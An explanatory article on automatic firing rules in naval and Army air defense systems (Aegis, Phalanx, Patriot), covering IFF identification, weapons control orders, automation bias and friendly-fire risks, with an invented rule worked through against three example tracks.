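# Automatic Firing Rules in Air and Missile Defense

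## How air defense crews decide to fire

Air and missile defense crews find aircraft and missiles in flight and destroy the hostile ones before they reach their targets. In most engagements a person orders each shot. Some systems can also fire without an order, under rules the crew set beforehand, and the crew can then only stop them. Three American examples are Aegis, the combined radar, computer and missile system of Navy cruisers and destroyers; Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that ships carry as a last defense against missiles; and Patriot, a mobile Army missile system that protects troops, air bases and cities.

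An automatic firing rule pairs an action with a list of conditions that a computer can check, such as speed, height, course, distance and the lack of a coded radio reply. A friendly aircraft can meet every condition. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Soldiers call a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces fratricide, or friendly fire. The Pentagon replaced "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" in December 2026, after an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz in an encounter with another U.S. aircraft, according to *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026).

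### From detection to assessment

The U.S. Army's 2020 air defense manual, *FM 3-01*, sets out an engagement sequence: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. The other services use different words for much the same actions. For *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, Calfee and Rowe (2004) interviewed five air defense experts and built a computer model of the eleven-person team on a Navy cruiser that runs a carrier group's air defense. Their account shows who on the team handles each step when an object appears low over the sea, heading for the cruiser.

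The radar systems controller operates the radar that detects and follows the object. The system opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, course and assigned identity, which is "unknown" at this stage. The identification supervisor then sends a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and begins voice queries and warnings when ordered. An electronic warfare officer checks whether the object is giving off radar signals typical of a fighter, an airliner or a missile. Another team member runs the data links that other ships and aircraft use to share what they have found.

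The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator combines this evidence into two labels for each track. Identification labels the track as friendly, neutral, unknown, hostile or a similar category, and classification labels it by type, such as aircraft or cruise missile. The U.S. Army treats classification as part of identification. In practice, a mistake about type can also determine how the crew judges allegiance, because a crew that believes a track is an incoming missile has little reason to ask whether it is friendly. Earlier research that Calfee and Rowe drew on found that officers compare a track with mental templates built from 22 cues. The most useful cues included radio emissions, course, speed, altitude, point of origin and the IFF reply.

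The next step is threat evaluation, in which the crew estimates what the object is heading for and where and when it would strike. Weapons assignment then matches the object with a launcher. On the cruiser, the force tactical action officer makes the major decisions about labeling tracks and releasing weapons, and the missile systems supervisor fires on orders. The team then assesses the result and, if the target has survived and time allows, fires again. The Army calls this method "shoot-look-shoot".

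A Patriot crew is much smaller. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a tactical control officer who identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant who helps with track information and fires the missile. The crew answers to a chain of headquarters, and orders to engage aircraft typically come from a more senior commander by voice and data link. If a unit loses all contact with its headquarters, its own commander takes full responsibility for firing. The U.S. Army calls this "autonomous operations", meaning that the unit is cut off from headquarters, not that the machine fires by itself.

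Correct information at any one of these steps can prevent a fratricide. *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that very few incidents came from mechanical failure alone, and that nearly all followed from a deliberate but mistaken human decision. It also cited a simulation of land combat in which fratricide disappeared if the forces had either perfect knowledge of where everyone was or perfect IFF. It is hard to name a single cause after an accident when any of several corrections would have prevented it.

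### What an IFF reply proves, and what silence does not

An IFF interrogator, whose antenna usually sits with the radar's, sends a pair of radio pulses toward the object at 1.03 gigahertz. A transponder on a friendly aircraft replies at 1.09 gigahertz, and the reply appears on the operator's screen beside the radar echo. The gap between the two pulses identifies the type of interrogation, or "mode". It is 3 microseconds for Mode 1 and 8 microseconds for Mode 3, which civilian air traffic control also uses.

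An enemy who sends the right pulses in these simple modes can make friendly aircraft give away their positions. Mode 4, which the American military used from the 1960s, added encryption. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993) describes a Mode 4 query as four timing pulses followed by up to 32 more that carry encrypted data. The transponder ignores the query if the data are invalid, and otherwise returns three pulses after one of sixteen possible delays. Coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used the unencrypted Mode 1 as well as Mode 4, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Tornado inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

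A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because friendly and civilian aircraft can fail to reply for many reasons. The transponder may have failed, perhaps without the pilot knowing, as the Ministry of Defence concluded had happened on the Tornado. The two sides may hold different codes, or an enemy may be jamming the signal. Airliners do not carry Mode 4, and in 1993 few American allies used the Mark XII, the family of equipment that included it. FlightGlobal has also reported that the Mark XII has limited range and that its signals tend to garble one another.

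Pilots sometimes leave identification queries unanswered on purpose. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they had switched off their transponders when entering enemy airspace because they feared that a query, even a friendly one, would reveal them. The agency added that where the United States controls the sky, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so a failure to answer would probably not justify firing. A Navy course for junior officers, *Division Officer Training*, equates "potentially hostile" with "unknown".

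Mode 5 has since replaced Mode 4. Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) reported that the Pentagon required all its systems to convert by June 30, 2020, and RTX, which makes IFF equipment, says the supply of new Mode 4 encryption keys ended that month. Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes all use Mode 5, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Mode 5 has stronger encryption and staggers its replies at random so that those from aircraft flying close together do not interfere with each other. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* also describes a "lethal interrogation", a final query before a weapon is released, which a Mode 5 transponder should answer even in standby. This helps when a pilot has put the transponder in standby to stay hidden, but a transponder without power cannot answer, and neither can an airliner without Mode 5 equipment.

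### Rules of engagement and the weapons control orders

Crews have to decide whether to fire on tracks whose identity nobody has proved. They follow rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom a force may fire. The Office of Technology Assessment described these rules as assumptions for deciding with imperfect knowledge, namely whether to treat an ambiguous target as friendly until proven hostile or as hostile until proven friendly. The first assumption raises the risk of letting an attacker through, and the second raises the risk that a crew will kill its own side.

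The rules usually combine two kinds of identification. Positive identification uses evidence about the object itself, such as an IFF reply, its radar signature or a pilot's sighting. Procedural identification depends on whether the object follows the published airspace rules, such as keeping to a set corridor at a set height and time. Under *JP 3-01*, the U.S. services' shared doctrine on air and missile threats, crews assume that an aircraft following the airspace rules is friendly. They may assume that an aircraft breaking them is hostile if it has not been positively identified.

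Commanders also publish hostile criteria, the conditions under which a crew may declare a track hostile. The U.S. Army gives as examples an aircraft that begins an attack, one that appears to be in an attack posture, and one that is not giving an appropriate friendly code. A friendly aircraft can also meet the last criterion if something silences its transponder. That criterion is the easiest of the three to automate, because a computer can record "no reply" without any judgment, whereas someone must first define "attack posture" in numbers.

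Three weapons control orders then set how freely units may fire:

- **Weapons hold**: fire only in self-defense or on the order of a proper higher authority.
- **Weapons tight**: fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons free**: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

The main difference between "tight" and "free" is that a crew may shoot down an unknown track under "free" but not under "tight". "Hold" protects even most tracks that the crew believes to be hostile, which limits the unit's role in defense against aircraft. Patriot units were under a permanent weapons hold against aircraft throughout the 1991 Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that no ground-based missile hit a friendly plane, despite many intrusions into Army air defense areas, but also that Patriot played essentially no part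 in defense against aircraft.

The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay, proposes that the same three orders should govern all autonomous weapons, with commanders choosing the stricter ones where friend and foe are hard to tell apart. The orders make clear who is responsible for each decision. But crews apply them to labels that a person or machine has already assigned, so "weapons tight" does not protect a friendly aircraft labeled hostile.

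Crews may fire in self-defense under all three weapons control statuses. According to *JP 3-01*, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. For an air defense battery, the plainest case is an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. Once a crew concludes that a track is such a missile and is heading toward them, they may fire without asking headquarters, even under "hold". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defense. The exception is hard to do without, because a battery might be destroyed while waiting for permission. But it also means that a misclassified track can bypass the usual identification safeguards.

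### Why time pressure led to automation

Radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth is round, so a ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it rises above the horizon. Geometry gives the distance. From a height of *h* meters, the line of sight to the horizon is about 3.57√*h* kilometers. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger, which raises the constant to 4.12. Adding the horizon distance of the radar to that of the target gives

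distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in meters.

For an antenna 20 meters above the water, a missile flying at 5 meters clears the horizon at a distance of 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometers. At 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 92 seconds. Doubling the height of the antenna adds only about 25 seconds. An airplane at 5,000 meters clears the horizon about 310 kilometers away and, at 250 meters per second, takes about 20 minutes to arrive. Weather changes these figures, sometimes considerably. The Navy's Aegis office began supporting research on how radar waves travel through different conditions in 1982, according to the naval affairs publisher CIMSEC.

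The crew cannot use all 92 seconds. If the ship's interceptor averages 900 meters per second and has to meet the missile at least 5 kilometers out, it must leave the ship within about 70 seconds of the missile's appearance. If the crew also wants five seconds to see whether the first shot worked, and time for a second, it must fire the first within about 56 seconds. The team must fit detection, the IFF challenge, identification, classification, threat ranking and the order to fire into that interval. The experts whom Calfee and Rowe interviewed suggested allowing a cautious officer up to 30 seconds for a decision and an aggressive one up to 10. Two 30-second decisions in a row would use up the whole interval, even with only one missile. If several missiles arrive together, the team has to divide the same time among them.

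Ballistic missiles give crews somewhat more time. Bertuccelli gave flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud and six to seven for the Al Hussein. He estimated that detection takes 20 seconds, verifying the track 10 to 60, and choosing a launcher and loading its data another 20, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. That could be more than half of an Al Samoud's flight, and the crew has less than the full flight time because the battery's own radar does not detect the missile at launch. Airplanes do not fly the high arc of a ballistic missile, so the U.S. Army recommends basing the rules for this threat on trajectory. Aircraft tend to give crews more time but are usually harder to identify.

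In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, wrote that mass kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first led the American services to automate parts of air defense. The threat of atomic bombers over the United States then sped up the work. From the late 1950s, a continental network called SAGE used reports from many radars to track aircraft and showed its operators which defenses were in range. At first, operators gave the orders to engage; later, the network could also send updates straight to the weapons. The Navy began a smaller version for its task forces, the Naval Tactical Data System, in 1956. Aegis and Patriot, which could carry out the whole sequence by themselves, followed in the 1980s.

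### The two modes, and automation bias

In semi-automatic mode, the system selects and ranks targets, and a person must order each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches at targets that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. Work calls a crew in automatic mode "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop". The computer may do exactly the same calculations in both modes, but if the crew is distracted or undecided, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and launches in automatic mode. Designers included the automatic modes for large raids that would overwhelm human operators. Both Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area.

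The choice of mode affects only the launch. Aegis and Patriot can also assign identities automatically, so a crew in semi-automatic mode may be approving a shot based on a label that no person has checked. *JP 3-01* says automatic identification reduces workload and saves time in a crowded sky. It also lists risks, including firing on friendly forces or civilians and accidentally protecting an enemy that the computer has labeled a friend.

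Whether an operator's approval adds any safety depends on how the operator uses the computer's label for a target. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong output, such as by firing at a friendly aircraft because the screen shows a missile. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as an attacker that the computer has marked as friendly.

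The definition depends on the word "warrants", so bias is hard to prove. A crew that fires on a false label has made a mistake, but it has shown bias only if it had reason to doubt the label or a practical way to check it in time. An officer with a minute to decide, no link to headquarters and one symbol on the screen may trust the machine because no other information is available.

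## What naval documents show about the firing rules in Aegis and Phalanx

Aegis crews set automatic rules by entering doctrine statements into the ship's computers. Each statement defines actions the system takes automatically on targets that meet specific conditions, according to *Fire Control Systems*, part of a Navy training manual for gunner's mates. Operators use the statements to control three programs: one that runs the main radar, one called command and decision that coordinates the ship's defense, and one that schedules each engagement and assesses the result. The next page of the manual, *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, lists the automatic operations that command and decision operators manage, including IFF challenges, data links, electronic warfare, alerts that users define for themselves, and engagements of air, surface and underwater targets.

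"Doctrine" usually means published guidance on how to fight. FAS's *Fighting Doctrine*, a set of Navy training slides, uses the word that way, for the many publications that together make up a "how to" manual for fighting the ship. An Aegis doctrine statement is much narrower and works more like an email filter.

*Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) lists five kinds of rule: IFF, identification, drop-track, Auto SM (for the ship's Standard Missile) and Auto-Special. Calfee was a Navy lieutenant when he wrote this master's thesis, which presents the simulation that Calfee and Rowe later described. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the same five in a comparison of Aegis with Patriot. It cites Calfee's thesis as a source, so its agreement with the thesis is not independent confirmation.

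### Rules that sort tracks

Under IFF doctrine, the crew chooses a range and a set of bearings, and the system automatically challenges aircraft inside that area. The identification supervisor then doesn't have to send challenges one at a time. The crew still has to decide what a missing reply means, unless another doctrine covers that case.

Identification doctrine assigns labels to tracks. The crew can specify criteria such as altitude, speed and course, according to Calfee, and Kahn and colleagues add location and the IFF reply. Calfee says crews typically use this doctrine to identify neutral aircraft such as airliners, whose flight is fairly predictable. Kahn and colleagues list friend, unknown and hostile among the labels it can assign. A statement that assigns only "neutral" can mistakenly exempt an attacker from automatic fire, but it cannot make a friendly aircraft eligible for it.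 Sailors can still identify tracks by hand while the system is in an autonomous mode.

Drop-track doctrine removes tracks that meet the crew's criteria for false ones, such as radar echoes from weather. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) puts the radar's capacity at more than 100 targets, so without this doctrine a watch team in heavy clutter would waste much of its time evaluating false tracks. Calfee describes the doctrine as reducing the number of tracks that both the crew and the weapon system process, and as removing clutter before it reaches the screen. Of the doctrines, it therefore leaves operators the least opportunity to act on any single track. If a real missile met the criteria, they would not see a symbol for it.

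A crew can activate these three doctrines separately or together. When they are active together, one statement can send the IFF challenge, another can assign a label if there is no reply, and a weapons doctrine may then act on that label. The crew may have considered each statement carefully without considering their combined effect.

### Rules that prepare or fire missiles

Auto SM and Auto-Special apply to tracks that meet the crew's conditions for a hostile and imminent threat to the ship. Calfee writes that they reduce reaction time and human error, and help most when a threat is approaching fast or the radar detects it very late.

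Calfee and Rowe describe Auto-Special as a defense against fast anti-ship cruise missiles that the ship detects at very close range. Once a track meets the specifications that people have entered, the ship fires surface-to-air missiles at it. Kahn and colleagues agree, and add that a person can halt the engagement. Before any target appears, the crew has therefore decided to fire on every track that meets the specifications, and it can then only veto individual engagements.

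The accounts differ on whether Auto SM can fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues write that it picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew, who must engage them manually. They say it corresponds to Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Calfee describes the two weapons doctrines together, and writes that "depending on the specifications" they either prepare the missiles until someone only has to push the fire button, or complete the engagement themselves. Read literally, this means Auto SM could also fire by itself.

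The difference matters even if Auto SM never fires. When the missiles are ready, the operator has only one button left to push, but an operator who receives a notification still has to start the engagement and may look at the track again while doing so.

Kahn and colleagues may have read Calfee's phrase as a distinction between the two doctrines, or they may have relied on their other source for Aegis, a 1991 Navy training manual. Calfee and Rowe's later article does not settle the question, because their simulation included only Auto-Special. The two names are weak evidence for Kahn and colleagues' version, since the Navy would have less need for Auto-Special if Auto SM could do the same thing, but the doctrines could instead differ in the targets they cover. Auto-Special is the only one of the two doctrines that all three accounts describe as firing without further human action.

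### Who sets the rules and who can stop a launch

According to Calfee, the watch team in the ship's combat information center chooses the parameters in advance and enters them. A Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, calls this "doctrine management" and describes it as manually inserting doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The manuals must include a chapter on the combat system's capabilities and limitations to help supervisors develop the ship's doctrine, and must cover the system's anti-air limits in both automatic and semi-automatic modes. So the Navy expects people aboard to write at least some of the rules and to know the system's limitations when they do.

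The Navy's job descriptions give some idea of who does what. *Fire Controlman (AEGIS) (FCA)* (U.S. Navy, 2025) lists configuring Aegis to the commanding officer's battle orders and carrying out pre-planned responses to those orders as tasks for junior petty officers, while more senior petty officers supervise the watch teams. A standard for other fire controlmen (U.S. Navy, 2023) assigns chief petty officers to develop pre-planned responses for air warfare. A pre-planned response can presumably include actions by people as well as by computers, so the term is probably broader than "doctrine statement".

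Whoever approves the conditions for Auto-Special in effect approves the shots. The statements presumably operate under the captain's authority, because the battle orders are the captain's, but it is less clear who must approve an individual statement or whether a higher headquarters can forbid one.

Writing a statement and activating it are separate decisions. A crew can prepare one for a dangerous strait, leave it inactive on the way there, and activate it when the threat rises. Once Auto-Special is active, to prevent a mistaken launch, someone has to notice that the system has selected a target, conclude that the selection is wrong, and halt the engagement in time. Kahn and colleagues write that Navy training favors human decisions over the system's, although this did not prevent the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* from shooting down an airliner in 1988.

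### Letting stored doctrine choose the weapon

A smaller naval system from about 1990 is better documented, and shows how much else a crew can decide in advance. *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations* (Roe, 1991) describes a new program for U.S. ships that carried both the short-range Seasparrow missile and a particular target-detecting radar. The missile system was aboard 59 U.S. Navy ships and 53 ships of twelve other countries. Roe worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped define the program's features.

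The program considers all missile tracks, and all incoming aircraft tracks labeled "unknown" or "hostile". It then selects those the ship may engage, based on identity, category, how close the track will pass, its position and speed, and any radio emissions. Next it ranks the threats by the time left to engage each one, which it calculates from distance, closing speed and heading, allowing for the target's ability to turn.

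Stored doctrine then selects either Seasparrow or the Rolling Airframe Missile, another short-range weapon, and sets the number of missiles in the salvo. It also determines whether the system assigns the target to the weapon automatically or semi-automatically. The inputs include how many missiles remain, how busy each launcher is and whether the weapons would interfere with each other. The designers' requirements added the rules of engagement, the ship's readiness and the environment to these inputs.

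Operators can define sectors around the ship and give each a different doctrine. A captain might want automatic engagement toward an enemy coast and semi-automatic engagement toward a friendly airfield. How much a person has to do would then depend on the direction a track came from, so it would be misleading to describe the ship as being in one mode.

Roe also describes how operators can stop an engagement in more detail than the Aegis accounts do. The operator has a "hold-fire" control and a "break-engage" control, which stops the engagement of a particular threat. The operator can also restart an engagement later. The firing officer for each weapon remains responsible for the actual engagement. If a target's label changes to "friend", the program cancels the assignment by itself, but this safeguard depends on someone or something correcting the label in time.

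A typical sequence from detection to engagement took 20 to 70 seconds. In the earlier example of a missile that crosses the horizon 92 seconds away, there is time for a second shot if the sequence takes 20 seconds, but not if it takes 70. After each shot, the program estimates whether the target survived. It puts surviving targets back in the queue and excludes those it counts as destroyed.

Roe acknowledged that most of the doctrine for choosing weapons was embedded in the program, and wanted operators to be able to do more with it. Some operators were "severely overloaded", which could make it harder for them to stop a mistaken shot. The system's main radar also gave no estimate of height, so the program could not have applied an altitude limit without data from another sensor. A designer who writes such a limit has to decide whether a track of unknown height passes or fails it.

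*Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, part of a Navy training manual, describes a similar choice in the Ship Self-Defense System. The system can recommend an engagement to the operators, or in automatic mode it can fire the weapons, jam the enemy's radar, launch decoys, or do several of these at once.

### Phalanx, the simplest case

Phalanx controls a single weapon, a 20-millimeter gun that fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute and has its own radar and fire control system. Once the crew enables automatic mode, the system searches for targets, evaluates them and fires without a further order. Calfee describes several modes, ranging from completely automated to manual targeting and firing.

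In Calfee's simulation, Phalanx has a range of one nautical mile (1,852 meters), which a missile flying at 300 meters per second covers in about six seconds. Even the aggressive officers in Calfee and Rowe's model take up to 10 seconds to decide, so an officer who waited until the missile was in range could easily approve the shot too late. In practice, the crew chooses when to enable the gun and when to switch it off, for instance while a friendly helicopter is landing.

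The short range also limits the harm from a mistake. In the same simulation, the cruiser's surface-to-air missiles reach 80 nautical miles and so cover an area 6,400 times as large. An automatic rule for those missiles could endanger aircraft far from the ship, unless the crew adds a distance limit.

### An invented rule and three tracks

The Navy does not publish its real conditions, but an invented rule can show how such a statement works. All the numbers here are made up, and deliberately round. The system fires two missiles at a track, unless an operator orders it to hold fire, if the track:

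- is within 40 kilometers of the ship, on a bearing between 0 and 90 degrees;
- is closing at more than 200 meters per second;
- is below 1,000 meters; and
- has not answered three IFF challenges.

Closing speed is the rate at which the distance to the ship shrinks. For a track moving at speed *v*, it equals *v* cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the track's direction of travel and the line to the ship. A track coming straight at the ship closes at its full speed, and one crossing at a right angle has a closing speed of zero.

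The sea-skimming missile, the airliner and the friendly fighter are all inside the sector. The missile flies straight at the ship at 300 meters per second. The airliner cruises toward the ship at 240 meters per second and answers in Mode 3, the civilian IFF mode. The fighter is returning to its carrier at 250 meters per second, on a path 30 degrees off the line to the ship, so it closes at 250 × 0.87, or about 217 meters per second. Its transponder has failed, and it has just descended below 1,000 meters.

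| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 40 km | Yes (25 km) | Yes (35 km) | Yes (30 km) |
| Closing above 200 m/s | Yes (300) | Yes (about 230) | Yes (about 217) |
| Below 1,000 m | Yes (5 m) | No (10,000 m) | Yes (990 m) |
| No IFF reply | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Fire | Do not fire | Fire |

The computer has applied the rule correctly to all three tracks. No sensor measures hostility, so the crew has chosen four conditions that sensors can measure and that usually accompany an attack. The fighter meets them for innocent reasons. It is low because it is about to land, closing because its carrier is near the cruiser, and silent because of a fault.

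The airliner is protected by both its altitude and its IFF reply, so the system would not fire on it if its transponder failed. The fighter's transponder was dead, so only its altitude protected it. It met every other condition of the rule, but the system took no action until it descended below 1,000 meters and met the last one. An operator watching only for engagements would have had no warning before then.

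Crews could reduce that problem with Aegis's user-defined alerts. If the crew set an alert with the same conditions as the firing rule, but with a ceiling of 3,000 meters and a longer range, a fighter descending at 25 meters per second would trigger the alert 80 seconds before the firing rule applied. The missile would trigger both at once. However, the looser alert would also go off for more harmless aircraft.

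Repeating the IFF challenge helps less when missed replies share a cause. A dead transponder, for example, misses every challenge, so repeating the challenge gives the ship no new information. Calfee's simulation assumes a 99 percent chance that the ship's IFF system detects an aircraft within 25 nautical miles (about 46 kilometers). If that meant one missed reply in a hundred, three in a row would happen one time in a million, but only if the misses were independent.

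The crew could change the rule to spare the fighter, but each change would also exempt some enemy missiles. A ceiling of 100 meters would exclude the fighter until the last moments before landing, and would also exclude a missile diving from high altitude. An exempt corridor for returning aircraft would protect any enemy missile that flew along it. A tighter speed limit would have a similar drawback, and the effect of moving such a threshold depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft lie on each side of it.

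It might be better to add a fifth condition, that the track must not be labeled "friend". A ship that had followed the fighter since takeoff would probably have labeled it correctly. But the label is attached to the track, so if the radar loses the fighter and picks it up again, the new track may begin as "unknown". On the cruiser, a team member known as Red Crown monitors friendly aircraft and may recognize the fighter. Red Crown or a colleague then has to correct the label, or have someone order hold-fire, before the missiles launch.

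People under time pressure may follow much the same rule. The 1991 manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, and told officers to send as many aircraft as possible to a contact that did not reply. If time was short, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. A person applying that instruction would also fire at the fighter, but could first try to get a look at it, which the invented rule does not include.

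ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, describes Aegis and Patriot as deterministic if-then code. Unlike with machine-learning systems, engineers can in principle specify their behavior completely and trace it afterward. With the invented rule, for example, anyone could have worked out from the four conditions, before the fighter took off, that the ship would fire at it. But someone would have had to think to test the rule against a fast, low-flying friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

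Some engineers have wanted to automate much more than a single firing rule. *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009) proposed software that would check and enforce the rules of engagement, leaving people only the power to override it. Sanders, a Navy officer, argued that missile defense is too fast for people to do more. This argument is stronger for ballistic missiles than for low-flying ones, because a ballistic missile's trajectory distinguishes it from an airplane. A rule that depends on "hostile intent" is much harder to automate, since someone has to replace the phrase with numbers like those in the invented rule.

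### What remains secret

The Navy's actual models of the cruiser's main radar, its detector of enemy radar signals and its IFF system were classified, so Calfee's simulation used simplified versions. Its figures for weapon ranges and IFF detection are therefore useful as illustrations but not as measurements of the real equipment.

Calfee and Rowe modeled an officer's evaluation of a track as a score, and set the cutoffs with advice from experts. A track scoring 470 is neutral at the lowest threat level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest. The model shows how a more alarmed crew can label a track differently on the same evidence, but it does not show the conditions in any ship's doctrine statements.

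Public documents also omit some facts that matter more than the exact speeds and altitudes. They do not establish whether an Auto-Special statement must exclude tracks labeled "friend", which statement prevails when two conflict, how many seconds an operator has to halt a launch, or how often crews activate Auto-Special with friendly aircraft nearby. Without the settings and a record of the flights around a ship, an outsider cannot calculate how often a friendly aircraft has met every condition for firing.

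## What Army manuals show about the Patriot's operating modes

The Army has published more about Patriot's rules than the Navy has about Aegis's, but one of the most detailed accounts, the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), is nearly forty years old. It explains the software's steps to crews, starting with the first search for a target. Patriot's main targets were then airplanes. From 1988 the Army also adapted the system to shoot down ballistic missiles.

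### The battery and the battalion

A Patriot battery has one radar, one control station and up to eight launchers. The crew points the radar toward the greatest expected threat, and the radar then steers its beam electronically, without rotating. The control station is a shelter on the back of a truck, and its computer runs the radar and launchers by cable and radio. Nobody works inside the radar or at the launchers during an air battle.

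Two of the three people in the station sit at display consoles, and the third handles communications. In the 1987 division of labor, one console operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure that the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft.

A battalion controls up to six batteries from a similar shelter, which has no radar of its own. Its staff normally enter the shared rules, including the criteria for identifying targets, and send them to the batteries over a digital radio link. During the battle, the battalion's computer works out which tracks from different batteries belong to the same object. It then sends each battery the object's identity and the history behind it. If two batteries label an object differently and the computer cannot resolve the conflict, the battalion's tactical director or an assistant has to decide.

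The battalion in turn answers to a brigade. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army handbook from 2000, describes three dedicated circuits between the two. One carries data, the tactical directors at each end use another to discuss the identification of tracks, and their assistants use the third for engagements, including orders to fire.

The link also preserves labels. If a battery loses track of an aircraft and then finds it again, the battalion can restore the old label as long as another battery tracked the aircraft in the meantime. Batteries that lose contact with the battalion can still exchange tracks with each other. A battery that also loses contact with the other batteries has only its own radar and IFF equipment, and would have to identify any aircraft it had lost track of from scratch.

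### Two settings that are easy to confuse

Patriot has one setting for identification and another for engagement. With automatic identification, the computer labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile. With manual identification, every track starts as unknown and an operator assigns the label. The engagement setting selects either the semi-automatic or the automatic mode described earlier.

In 1987 the U.S. Army preferred automatic identification, which it considered faster, more reliable and more consistent than manual identification. Operators could then concentrate on unusual cases and checking the computer's labels. The Army stated no similar preference for automatic engagement and told crews to set the engagement mode according to their unit's standing procedures.

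A crew can combine the settings in four ways. With automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, a person approves each shot but may not have checked the label.

The opposite combination, manual identification with automatic engagement, can let the computer fire at a target that no person has judged. With manual identification, every track begins as unknown, and under "weapons free" the computer may fire at unknown tracks, so it could fire at one that an operator was too busy to label. A valid encrypted reply in Mode 4 would still protect a friendly aircraft, because the computer records it under either identification setting.

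### How the computer labels a track

With automatic identification, the computer keeps a score for each track and reviews it every few seconds. It adds points for friendly signs and subtracts them for hostile ones. The signs include where the track came from, whether it is in a safe-passage corridor or a prohibited area, its speed, its IFF replies, whether it is jamming the radar, and whether it appeared suddenly. The computer labels the track friendly if the total is high enough, hostile if it is low enough, and unknown if it is in between.

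The invented Aegis rule required a track to meet every condition before the ship would fire. With a score, one strong piece of evidence can make up for the lack of another, so a track can be labeled hostile without showing every hostile sign. A friendly aircraft can also break one rule and still avoid that label.

The Army put the real point values in a classified manual, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the computer labels a track hostile at −50 or below. A fighter returning to base strays into a restricted area (−30 points) and appears suddenly from behind a ridge (−30). If its transponder answers in an unencrypted mode (+40), its total is −20 and the computer labels it unknown. If its transponder is dead, the fighter loses no points for failing to answer, but it doesn't get the 40 points either, so its total is −60 and the computer labels it hostile.

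The software had three sets of point values, for peacetime, increased alert and war. Crews could switch between the sets but could not change their values. If the peacetime set subtracted only 10 points for a sudden appearance, the silent fighter would score −40 and stay unknown. Switching to the wartime set would then reclassify it as hostile, even if its behavior had not changed.

A valid Mode 4 reply makes the track a "true friend" regardless of its score, even if an operator has labeled it hostile. Operators can revoke the "true friend" label but cannot assign it. A reply in Mode 3, which airliners use, has less effect. The Army warned that an officer might have to relabel a track by hand if the computer had labeled it hostile or unknown despite a Mode 3 reply.

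An operator's label normally overrides the computer's, but when identification is automatic, pressing "unknown" clears the existing label and lets the computer choose again. An operator who doubts a hostile label and presses "unknown" might therefore see "hostile" return a few seconds later, because the evidence has not changed. Pressing "friend" would prevent that, but an operator who is merely unsure may be reluctant to press it.

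### From a label to a launch

The computer next checks whether the label and the weapons control order allow it to fire at the track. The table shows when the general rules in the 1987 manual allow a battery in automatic mode to fire without further human action.

| Label | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of friend | No | No | No |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
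| Hostile | No | Yes | Yes |

Under "hold", operators can still fire manually at a track labeled hostile. To fire at a track labeled friend, they must first change the label to hostile.

The order can vary from one part of the sky to another. A battalion might set "tight" for most of its area and "hold" for the space where friendly aircraft refuel. This lets planners protect friendly aircraft without knowing which individual tracks are friendly, as long as the aircraft stay where planners expect them. If the crew selects nothing, the battery is in "tight".

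The computer then ranks the eligible targets by threat in a "to-be-engaged queue", which appears on both consoles. In automatic mode it engages targets from the top of the queue, and may move to the next one if it cannot engage the first immediately. In semi-automatic mode the operators engage targets, mainly in the same order. The computer therefore still directs their attention, and a false target at the top could take up time they need for a real one.

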